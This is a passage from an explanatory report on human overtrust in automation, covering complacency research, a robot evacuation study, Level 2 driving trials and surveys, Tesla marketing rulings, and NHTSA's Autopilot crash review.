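On the complacency questionnaire that Lee and See discussed, high scorers caught more automation failures than low scorers, which suggests that trust does not drive monitoring in a simple way. *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) describes the questionnaire's development with 139 undergraduates, followed by another 175 who gave similar results. The questionnaire's content may be part of the reason it failed to identify people likely to miss failures. One item says that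 people save time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers, and reasonable agreement with that reveals little about how often someone will look at a gauge.

Beliefs about the particular aid predicted errors better in Skitka's experiment. Students who thought that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Those who thought it made their responses more accurate also made more of both (0.44 and 0.59). Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid was wrong made fewer omission errors (−0.35) and fewer commission errors (−0.44). Skitka's prose summary mistakenly reports the reverse of this last relationship, that students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors.

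A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variation between people, and one of −0.44 for about 19%. These correlations are useful but far too weak to predict who will miss a given failure. They also come from only 39 students, who answered after the task. A student who checked the instruments would have noticed more of the aid's mistakes and so estimated a higher failure rate. Careful monitoring may therefore have lowered trust, rather than resulted from low trust.

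The students' average estimates fit a simple account of overtrust even less well. The aid announced 94% of events and gave correct instructions 94% of the time, but the students guessed about 81% and 82%. Judging by these estimates, they distrusted the aid, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Correcting their estimates would have meant telling them that the aid was better than they thought.

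Prinzel found that people who were confident in their own monitoring were less prone to complacency, but that this confidence also limited how they used automation to manage their workload and was associated with other lapses of awareness. Two people who trust a system equally may therefore supervise it quite differently if their self-confidence differs.

### Following a robot that had just failed

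People monitoring gauges may miss a failure because they are busy, but people can also see a machine fail and still follow it. Robinette and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Each participant first interacted with a guide robot in an ordinary task, and for some participants the robot performed badly. Artificial smoke and a fire alarm then simulated an emergency, and the participant had to decide whether to follow the robot. The study had 42 volunteers in total, most of them students, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016).

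In the main experiment, everyone followed the robot, regardless of how well it had just performed. This surprised the researchers, who had set out to learn whether people would trust a rescue robot at all. One of them, Alan Wagner, later suggested that the more important question might be how to stop people from trusting it too much.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked participants to navigate a virtual maze and choose whether to use a robot guide. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, where some of the work took place, notes that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. It suggests that people behaved differently in the smoke-filled building because the robot became an authority figure there, and people were more willing to trust it under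 time pressure.

That may be right, but the participants also knew they were taking part in university research. Some may have followed the robot because they trusted the researchers not to lead them into a fire, or because they thought the experiment called for it. If so, they had good reason to feel safe, and their behaviour is weaker evidence of how they would treat the same robot in a real fire. The contrast with the maze at least shows that distrustful choices in an on-screen task do not guarantee the same choices in a real corridor.

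Newer evidence on partly automated cars is also mixed. The meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes at the outset that some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, while others did not.

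## Driving studies in simulators, on test tracks and on public roads

Researchers can record where drivers look and also what they expect a car to do. In *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020) compared drivers' trust in a car with the judgement of the engineers building it. This comparison comes close to measuring calibration directly.

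The car was a modified Renault Twizy, intended to run without a driver on a Dutch university campus. Three engineers rated how reliably it would handle nine urban situations, from 1 (it should never be in this situation) to 5 (it would cope perfectly). Then 62 students and staff, none of whom had used an automated car, experienced the same situations in a simulator. The simulation paused just before each one, and the participants rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the car could handle it.

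| Situation | Drivers' median trust | Engineers' median rating | Drivers compared with engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 3 | 4 | Distrust |
| Crosswalk | 3 | 4 | Distrust |
| Roadblock | 3 | 4 | Distrust |
| Junction | 4 | 3 | Overtrust |
| Uphill road | 5 | 4 | Overtrust |
| Each of the other four | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |

The drivers' median ratings averaged 3.8 over the nine situations, and the engineers' averaged 3.9. So the drivers were about right overall but wrong in five of the nine situations, which is the poor resolution that Lee and See described. Drivers tended to explain their ratings by how clearly they could see obstacles and oncoming traffic, but the car may not detect something that a person sees easily. At the junction, most drivers thought the car would cross safely, while the engineers worried about whether it would detect a crossing truck.

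The engineers were predicting how an unfinished car would behave, though, and nobody knew its true reliability. The engineers also didn't always agree with each other. For the roundabout, where drivers and engineers seem to match, the published spread of the engineers' scores fits only ratings of 1, 4 and 5. The drivers' general trust in automated vehicles rose slightly during the session, from 4.13 to 4.36 out of 7, even though they had not seen the car deal with any of the nine situations.

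### How a first drive changes trust

In *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018) questioned 106 employees of the Dutch road authority before, just after and two weeks after they first experienced partial automation. Each employee drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, an urban road and a rural road, with an expert in the passenger seat, and also rode in the back while others drove.

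Afterwards, they trusted the car more to keep its lane and distance on a motorway (4.62 out of 5, up from 4.21) and to cope when the vehicle ahead braked hard (4.04, up from 3.49). Their trust fell in five other situations. It fell most for motorway curves, from 3.63 to 2.81, and most of the drivers had found that the cars sometimes strayed out of lane on tight bends. Trust also fell for a deer crossing the road and for driving at night, although nobody had experienced either. Most of these changes remained two weeks later.

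Walker and colleagues interpret the changes as better calibration. This is convincing for the deer, because none of the cars could detect animals, but less so for night driving. They give no figures for how well the cars drove in the dark, and the lower ratings might just reflect general caution. The drivers had also heard an introductory talk and the expert's explanations, so something other than the driving may have changed their minds.

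In the study of adaptive cruise control described earlier, by contrast, trust rose over repeated drives and people forgot the limits they had not encountered. Both findings could hold if instruction makes new users more discerning and uneventful driving then reduces this, but a two-week follow-up is too short to tell. Trust may also be slow to respond to events on the road. *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* found that neither driving conditions nor conflicts between the driver and the automation affected trust. Of the bodily signals in that study, skin conductance responded most clearly to risky events, but it differed clearly from its baseline in fewer than half of them, so these signals could not replace ratings.

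### Crashing into an object in plain view

A trust rating doesn't show what a driver will do when the car fails. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this on a track in Sweden with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing automated driving. For 30 minutes, each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself almost faultlessly behind a lead car at up to 70 km/h. The lead car then swerved to reveal a stationary object in the lane about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag.

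In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise the car and no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the object appeared. The car braked by itself, so nobody crashed.

The other 76 drivers had a car that would not brake for the object. Sixteen of them read a two-page manual on the car's limits and their duty to supervise it. The remaining 60 had a 30-minute training session, which covered objects in the road that the car would not detect. All 76 got warnings if they looked away too long, and 30 of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

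These measures kept the drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points) still hit the object while looking at it. The drivers who crashed rated their trust that the car could handle the situation at an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object. Several said they had expected the car to brake or steer because it had driven well up to then.

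An earlier failure did not reliably make drivers more wary. For the 16 drivers who had the manual, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of them did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video of the same 76 drivers to time their reactions. Drivers could glimpse the object from a crest in the road before the lead car hid it again. High-trust and low-trust drivers showed surprise at about the same moment, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But the median low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the median high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, those times correspond to 37 and 21 metres.

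All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, a crash rate of 46% for that group. None of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed. By the exact calculation behind the rule of three, zero crashes among 26 drivers is still compatible with a crash rate of up to 11%, which is far below the high-trust group's rate.

Among the 60 drivers who had the training session, requiring hands on the wheel did not measurably reduce crashes or make drivers steer sooner. Nine of the 30 with the requirement crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it. Because the groups were small, the difference in crash rates has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the study could have missed a useful benefit. Pipkorn and colleagues add that holding the wheel might help more in other kinds of failure, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way, because the driver may counter-steer by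 reflex.

The link between trust and crashing is probably weaker than it appears from the ratings, because drivers rated their trust after the event. Drivers who have just hit a garbage bag have a reason to say they trusted the car, and those who swerved in time may remember being wary all along. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association rather than proof that trust caused the crashes.

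The test track may also have encouraged drivers to wait. They had researchers in the back seat, no other traffic and a soft object ahead. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. As with the volunteers who followed a robot through smoke, some may have trusted the experimenters more than the machine. Volvo's employees may also think unusually well of its cars. The experiments had no comparison group driving by hand, so they can't show how many of the crashes the automation caused, although it's hard to believe that a quarter of alert drivers would steer into a parked car they were looking at.

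### Inattention and wrong expectations

A driver can miss a failure by looking elsewhere, or by seeing the danger and waiting for the car to deal with it. Let a be the share of failures that the driver does not see in time, and e the share of the remaining failures in which the driver waits too long because they expect the car to act. The miss rate in the joint risk formula is then

m = a + (1 − a) × e

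Suppose a is 20% and e is 25%, so the driver misses 40% of failures. A perfect attention alert would reduce a to zero, but the driver would still miss 25%. Completely correcting the driver's expectations without improving their attention would leave a miss rate of 20%.

In the track experiments with reminders, a was close to zero, so the 28% crash rate is mostly an estimate of e for one kind of surprise. By contrast, the San Antonio driver apparently understood his car's limits but wasn't watching the road.

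An obstacle fills more of the driver's view as the car approaches it. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who wrongly expect the car to brake let the obstacle grow larger in their view before responding, and by then it may be too late to steer. This would explain why the high-trust drivers noticed the object as early as the others but acted later.

Alerts and cameras that track the driver's eyes can reduce inattention, but they can't detect when a driver who is watching the road wrongly expects the car to act. The driver has to know at the critical moment that it won't. Cooperative steering, in which the driver and the car steer together, and some kinds of training are meant to make that clear. The training session in the track experiments evidently wasn't enough, since 16 of the 60 people who had it still crashed, typically between a day and two weeks later.

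The two problems can also occur in the same person. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of these drivers by Tivesten and others, which found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road in the preceding half hour. High trust may have led them to watch less and then wait longer, in which case a and e rise together. Monitoring drivers' eyes could therefore identify some of the people most likely to have wrong expectations, even if making them look at the road doesn't correct those expectations.

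Inaction alone is poor evidence of what a driver expected. In *Do you trust me?* (2023), a hidden human driver played the part of the automation. After a couple of hours on public roads, most participants did not intervene when the car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. The researchers inferred, without asking them, that the participants trusted the system. But doing nothing was reasonable because the car was handling the hazard, and a driver who had frozen would not have intervened either.

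### A month with partial automation

Short experiments can't show which habits form over weeks. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (2024) measured attention during ten-minute simulator drives, and notes that the changes it found might take longer to appear in a real car. To study habits over a longer period, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people Volvo S90s for four weeks and filmed them driving. The cars had Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation.

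In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) reported that the first ten drivers became more likely to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel the longer they used Pilot Assist.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) now carries a correction because the researchers found errors in how they had coded the video. According to the correction, drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The 17-fold figure appears to be a comparison with manual driving, however. In a later analysis of the same drivers, the odds of having both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks were 17 times those in manual driving and about ten times those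 with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. Even in the last two weeks, their hands were off the wheel only 6.2% of the time, up from 0.5%.

That later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), brought the total to 29 drivers. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups: A drove before both updates, B between them and C after both. The table gives the percentage of highway driving time that each group spent on distracting tasks such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

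| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they were monitoring an unfamiliar system. Their distraction with it then more than tripled, a rise that was statistically significant in group B but narrowly missed significance in group A. Bainbridge would have predicted this pattern, but it comes from very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for 1.0 hour in total and group B for 0.6 hours. Group B was distracted for 24.7% of that time, or about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on things like eating, drinking and grooming.

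Group C used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours, so its figures are based on much more driving. From the start, these drivers were distracted for about a third of that time. The software updates might explain this, since the new version kept the automated steering on more continuously. But the researchers also recruited group C by highway mileage and emphasised the system's benefits when introducing it, whereas groups A and B heard more about its limits. The study can't separate these explanations.

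A much larger study, NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, found no such effect. It followed 120 drivers for four weeks each, including 70,384 miles with the car controlling both steering and speed. Drivers did other things at the wheel, but this was unrelated to whether they were using the automation.

Averaging over the month might explain some of the disagreement. Over all four weeks, group A's drivers were distracted for about 11% of their time with Pilot Assist and 14% of their time driving by hand. Those averages would make the automation look harmless or even helpful, although distraction with it rose sharply during the month. Averaging would not hide group C's distraction, so differences between the cars, the drivers or the instructions probably matter too.

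The Volvo figures also don't show that automation makes people distracted. Drivers may switch it on because they want to eat or are getting sleepy. In *Prevalence of drowsy distracted driving while using partial driving automation*, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety described a plan to check for this in recordings of more than 230 drivers. If drivers mainly save distracting tasks for when the automation is on, it may move distraction from one part of the trip to another without adding much. This could make driving safer overall, depending on how well the automation performs while the driver is busy.

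### Learning to satisfy the alerts

Drivers also adapt to the alerts meant to keep them attentive. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied 14 people new to partial automation during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, the car's partial automation system, Autopilot, monitored attention only through a sensor that measured force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected too little force, the car showed a reminder, which escalated if the driver didn't respond. If the driver still didn't respond, the car eventually slowed to a stop and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

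IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that drivers triggered 3,858 warnings over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and only 72 warnings escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalations fell by 64%.

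The video suggested that drivers had not become more attentive, although a manufacturer that saw only the escalations might conclude that they had. Drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel in the seconds around each reminder, and they took their hands off again sooner after it ended. They had learned that the sensor required only a small force on the wheel every so often.

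The number of reminders is a rough measure of inattention, because about half of them came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Some of the 26% rise could therefore reflect a lighter grip. The study is also too small to show whether the drivers became less safe. At the ordinary US rate of police-reported crashes, 12,000 miles would produce about 0.04 crashes, so there would probably have been none even if the risk had risen tenfold.

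## Surveys and interviews on what people believe about automation

Researchers have to ask drivers what they think their car can do, because video of them nudging the wheel to satisfy an alert doesn't reveal it. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes a survey of about 600 regular users of partial automation, roughly 200 for each of three systems. Although all three systems need constant supervision, 53% of people using Cadillac's Super Cruise, 42% using Tesla's Autopilot and 12% using Nissan and Infiniti's ProPILOT Assist said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

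With 200 people per system, the 30-point gap between Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist is far too large to be due to chance. The 11-point gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot is only just larger than the margin of error, about 10 points.

IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that early adopters still had a poor understanding of the technology's limits. That may be true of many of them, but a driver who knows the limits and eats at the wheel anyway could also truthfully report being comfortable treating the car as self-driving. Users' answers about which activities were safe are better evidence of mistaken beliefs. Super Cruise users were the most likely to say that an activity they considered unsafe with the system off was safe with it on, and ProPILOT Assist users were the least likely.

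The survey can't show how much of this comes from the cars, because owners choose what they buy. Someone who wants a car that drives itself may pick a Tesla. The owners also differed in gender and age. Most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, while ProPILOT Assist owners were split about evenly between men and women. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50.

Users can also be wrong about what has happened to them. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had once switched off and would not restart, which is how both systems lock out inattentive drivers. IIHS found that some of them had confused a temporary suspension with a lockout. Most people who had received attention reminders said the reminders made them feel safer, but the later video study of Tesla drivers suggests that people can respond to reminders without paying more attention.

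### What makes a ride feel safe

Drivers of Level 2 cars mostly report feeling safe. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) analysed 1,137 responses to an online questionnaire, about 600 of which included ratings of the respondent's own car. Of the drivers who rated the statement "I feel safe most of the time", 87% agreed. But 21% agreed that they were concerned about their general safety most of the time, so some drivers must have agreed with both statements. They may have taken "general safety" to include everything else on the road.

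The sample probably over-represents people who like their cars. The researchers recruited at Tesla charging stations, through Tesla owners' clubs and forums, on social media and among employees of Toyota, which co-funded the project. Owners who disliked the automation enough to leave it off had less reason to answer.

In the same questionnaire, 88% of drivers said they monitored the car's performance most of the time, and only 22% said they engaged in other activities while using the automation. These answers are hard to trust, since drivers know what they are supposed to say, and the video from the month-long Volvo trial showed plenty of distraction. Yet even drivers' own answers showed some loss of attention, with 79% reporting that they always monitored the road ahead when driving by hand and 62% reporting that they did so with the automation on.

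Drivers who felt safer also trusted their cars more. In Nordhoff and colleagues' statistical model, a driver one standard deviation higher in felt safety scored 0.69 standard deviations higher in trust. They modeled felt safety as the cause of trust, whereas Nordhoff and Hagenzieker later proposed that trust causes felt safety. Their questionnaire also couldn't show which causes the other.

Interviews give a better idea of where feelings of safety and trust come from. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalysed 99 of the 103 interviews behind Nordhoff and Hagenzieker's study, so the two studies are not independent. The interviewees were testing Full Self-Driving Beta, Tesla's more ambitious Level 2 system. The researchers searched the transcripts for remarks mentioning both a driving task and a feeling of safety or trust,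 then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted.

| Task | Car did what the driver wanted, driver felt safe | Car did not, driver felt safe | Car did not, driver felt unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 19 | 7 | 21 |
| Changing lanes | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Accelerating | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Keeping in lane | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 41 | 13 | 37 |

Drivers never said in these remarks that they felt unsafe when the car had done what they wanted. But in 13 of the 50 remarks (26%) about the car doing something else, the driver still felt safe. These are counts of remarks, not people, and the keyword search would have missed drivers who used other words.

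Some drivers felt safe because taking over was easy. One who kept a foot near the accelerator felt very safe because they could quickly override sudden braking. Another braked for stop signs whenever the car slowed too late, and had never felt unsafe. Both drivers were judging the car and themselves together, which is what joint risk measures. But a driver can be confident of catching failures after meeting only the easy ones. The Volvo employees who hit a garbage bag on the test track did so while watching the road.

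Other drivers felt safe because they thought the car drove better than they did. One said it moved into lanes that didn't look faster but turned out to be, too often for it to be coincidence. A driver who has learned to see odd manoeuvres as skill may be slower to recognise a mistake. However, the remarks about lane changes are weaker evidence that poor driving can feel safe. Suryana and colleagues counted one in which the driver praised the car for leaving its turn signal on throughout the lane change, which is different from how a human drives but hardly bad driving.

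Felt safety also depends on personality. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker found that people who were anxious when driving by hand tended to trust the automation less and feel less safe with it. The driver who admitted to overtrusting Autopilot, and carried on, is a problem for any survey that treats knowledge as a sign of safe use. This driver might have seemed well informed when asked about the system's limits, but might also have been among the 42% in response to IIHS's question.

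### Product names and marketing

Regulators have blamed some of these beliefs on the names manufacturers give their systems. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a summary of its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA argued that the name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much. It noted that other manufacturers use words like "assist", "sense" or "team", which imply that the driver and the car work together.

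This is a regulator's judgement rather than a measurement, and IIHS's figures only partly support it. ProPILOT Assist had by far the fewest users who were comfortable treating the car as self-driving, which fits the argument. But Super Cruise had the most, though its name suggests only a better cruise control. Its design and advertising are more likely explanations. The system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its ads showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song.

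In a survey published in 2019, Eric Teoh of IIHS gave about 2,000 drivers the names of five Level 2 systems without saying who made them. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names, including Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems that allowed it. Many respondents had presumably heard of Autopilot already, so the result reflects its reputation as well as its name. Testing an invented name would separate the effect of the name from that of the reputation.

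The dispute over names led to a ruling in California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), from May 2021 Tesla advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed accusations in November 2023. After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative judge found the two names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days.

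In December 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty, permanently staying the manufacturing suspension and giving Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced in February that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would therefore keep its licences.

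Tesla complied but sued to overturn the ruling. According to EVMagz, it argued that regulators had not proved that the marketing led consumers to believe the cars could operate without human supervision. The DMV's announcements include no estimate of how many people the names misled. That number would be hard to estimate now, because most owners have also seen news reports, online videos, the manual and the car's own warnings. A related problem arose in a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a federal appeals court decertified the class because there was no proof that all its members had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

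Names and advertising probably affect what people believe, especially people who have never used the system. But the evidence doesn't show how much a new name would change the behaviour of someone who has driven with Autopilot for years.

### Fear of driverless cars

Most Americans make the opposite error about driverless cars. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) polled 1,112 US adults in May. It found that 65% thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, while 7% thought the driverless car was safer. As passengers, 61% would feel unsafe in a driverless car, compared with 12% in a car driven by a person. Yet Waymo's driverless taxis have so far had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Some respondents who chose the human driver may still have been right, since "a driverless car" could also mean a worse system than Waymo's.

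The motoring organisation AAA has surveyed US drivers for years about their fear of self-driving cars. The share afraid of fully self-driving cars rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet (2023). It fell to 61% by 2025, with 26% unsure and 13% willing to trust one, as InsideEVs reported. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found the British the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

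How much fear surveys find depends on what they ask. AAA found that 13% would trust a self-driving car, while YouGov found that 29% would feel at least somewhat safe as a passenger in one. The surveys differ in sample and year, but also in wording, and "trust" probably sets a higher bar than "somewhat safe". In YouGov's survey, only 34% expected road deaths and injuries to increase if driverless cars became widespread, about half the share who thought human drivers were currently safer. Some respondents may have been imagining better future cars, since 51% expected driverless cars to be safer in 50 years than they are now.

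AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) avoids some of these problems by surveying about 2,000 people each year with the same questions. Respondents first watched a video explaining the levels of automation, and the analysis left out people who still reported little or no understanding of them. Over the period, trust in Level 2 to reduce crashes rose, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Drivers also became more likely to say they would feel safest with Level 2 in their own car.

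Drivers' concerns in 2025 followed the same order. About 81% were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions in a Level 5 car, compared with 47% for Level 2. The greater concern about Level 5 is somewhat reasonable, because a Level 5 car has no supervisor to catch a failure, but few respondents could have known how the joint risks compare.

Comfort with Level 5 taxis, buses and private cars fell over the years, but comfort with Level 5 trains and subways rose, so people don't seem to be turning against automation in general. The foundation suggests that news coverage of robotaxis, including reports of them driving past stopped school buses, may have raised doubts. This fits people's tendency to give too much weight to rare dangers they learn about from descriptions, though the survey didn't ask what respondents had read.

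The foundation also followed 316 drivers who answered both early and late in the period. Of those who had first preferred Level 5 for their own car, 57% later chose a lower level, and 49% of those who had first preferred no automation later chose a higher one. Some of this drift towards the middle would happen even if people answered partly at random, because people at either end of the scale can move in only one direction.

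Better understanding of automation has not reduced people's fear of it, at least so far. Pavlov (2026), in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*, cites research by the firm J.D. Power in which the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58% in two years, but the firm's index of confidence in the technology did not change.

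### People who have ridden in a driverless car

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with them. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) reports a survey of 8,567 US adults, about 7% of whom had ridden in a driverless car. Of those riders, 72% said they would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else.

People who were already comfortable are more likely to take a ride, so the higher comfort among riders doesn't prove that riding reduces fear. For this selection to explain the whole gap, comfortable people would have to be about eight times as likely as others to have taken a ride. In the survey, comfortable riders made up about 5% of all adults (72% of 7%), and other riders made up about 2%. Since 24.7% of all adults were comfortable, about 20% of comfortable people had taken a ride, compared with just under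 3% of the rest.

That difference is large but plausible. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 and over, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college or an associate degree. Living near the service isn't enough to make people try it. In Los Angeles County, where driverless taxis already operate, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 residents had recently used one. Both explanations are probably partly true. A study could measure how much of the gap comes from the ride itself by offering free rides to a random half of a group of non-riders and questioning everyone before and after.

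Riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable, but the two groups were about equally likely to want a way to take manual control if something went wrong.

Even if riding does make people comfortable, a few uneventful trips are no better evidence of safety than a driver's uneventful year.

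## Investigations of crashes with Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and BlueCruise

The NTSB has investigated crashes involving partial automation since 2016, when a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in Williston, Florida. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his trip, and the car sensed force from his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB later investigated Tesla crashes in Culver City and Mountain View, California, and in Delray Beach, Florida. It found that inattention or distraction stemming from overreliance on the automation was among the probable causes of all four crashes. It did not consider unfamiliarity with the system a factor in any of them.

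The evidence of inattention varied. The Mountain View driver was playing a game on his phone. In the other three crashes, the NTSB inferred inattention because the drivers did not respond to obvious hazards despite having time to react. This inference is reasonable but not certain, since 21 drivers on Volvo's test track hit an object they were looking at.

### NHTSA's review of 956 Autopilot crashes

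NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety, has examined far more crashes in less detail. Its Autopilot investigation began with crashes at scenes where emergency crews were working and grew into a review of 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA sorted them as follows.

| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
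| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently cancelled the automated steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Set aside: Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA therefore based its case against Autopilot on 467 crashes, about half the total. It set aside more than half of the fatal crashes, so citing all 29 as deaths caused by Autopilot would be wrong. The 13 fatal frontal crashes killed 14 people.

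NHTSA studied 143 of the frontal crashes in detail, using video from the cars' cameras, crash recorders and data logs. For 109 of them, it could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact. The time was more than ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in eight. So in 59 of the 109 crashes (54%), an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. A car at 70 mph travels about 510 feet in five seconds.

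In 135 incidents where the records showed the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% did not steer or steered that late. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Tesla at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

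NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, describes all 211 frontal crashes as leaving an attentive driver adequate time to avoid or mitigate the collision. NHTSA acknowledged that a driver with less than two seconds' warning may only be able to mitigate the crash, by hitting the obstacle more slowly. It also had measured viewing times for only about half of the 211 crashes. The evidence is strong that many of the crashes were avoidable, but it doesn't establish that all of them were.

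Neither the viewing times nor the braking records show where the drivers were looking. A driver who brakes half a second before impact may have just looked up from a phone, or may have been watching the obstacle and waiting for the car to brake. In the earlier formula for missed failures, the distracted driver counts towards a and the waiting driver towards e. NHTSA attributed the pattern to drivers not being engaged enough in driving. If most of them were instead watching and waiting for the car to brake, better eye monitoring would have prevented few of these crashes.

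The 111 crashes in which drivers apparently cancelled the automated steering by accident involved a different mistake. Autopilot combines automated steering with cruise control. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, the steering switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed while nobody steered it. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. These drivers may have had an accurate idea of what Autopilot could do, but not known that its steering was off.

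### The "critical safety gap" and the recall

NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected Autopilot to do and what it could do, which this report calls overtrust. NHTSA traced the gap to a mismatch between Autopilot's weak system for keeping drivers engaged and its permissive operation, meaning it was easy to switch on and took a large share of control.

In the other manufacturers' Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested, drivers could adjust the steering by hand, and the automated steering would pause and then resume by itself. Autopilot resisted the driver's input and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving at all. The drivers who crashed had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. A system that takes over so much of the driving needs stricter checks than one that drivers must regularly correct.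 NHTSA judged that Tesla did the reverse, pairing such a system with weaker checks, and called the company an industry outlier.

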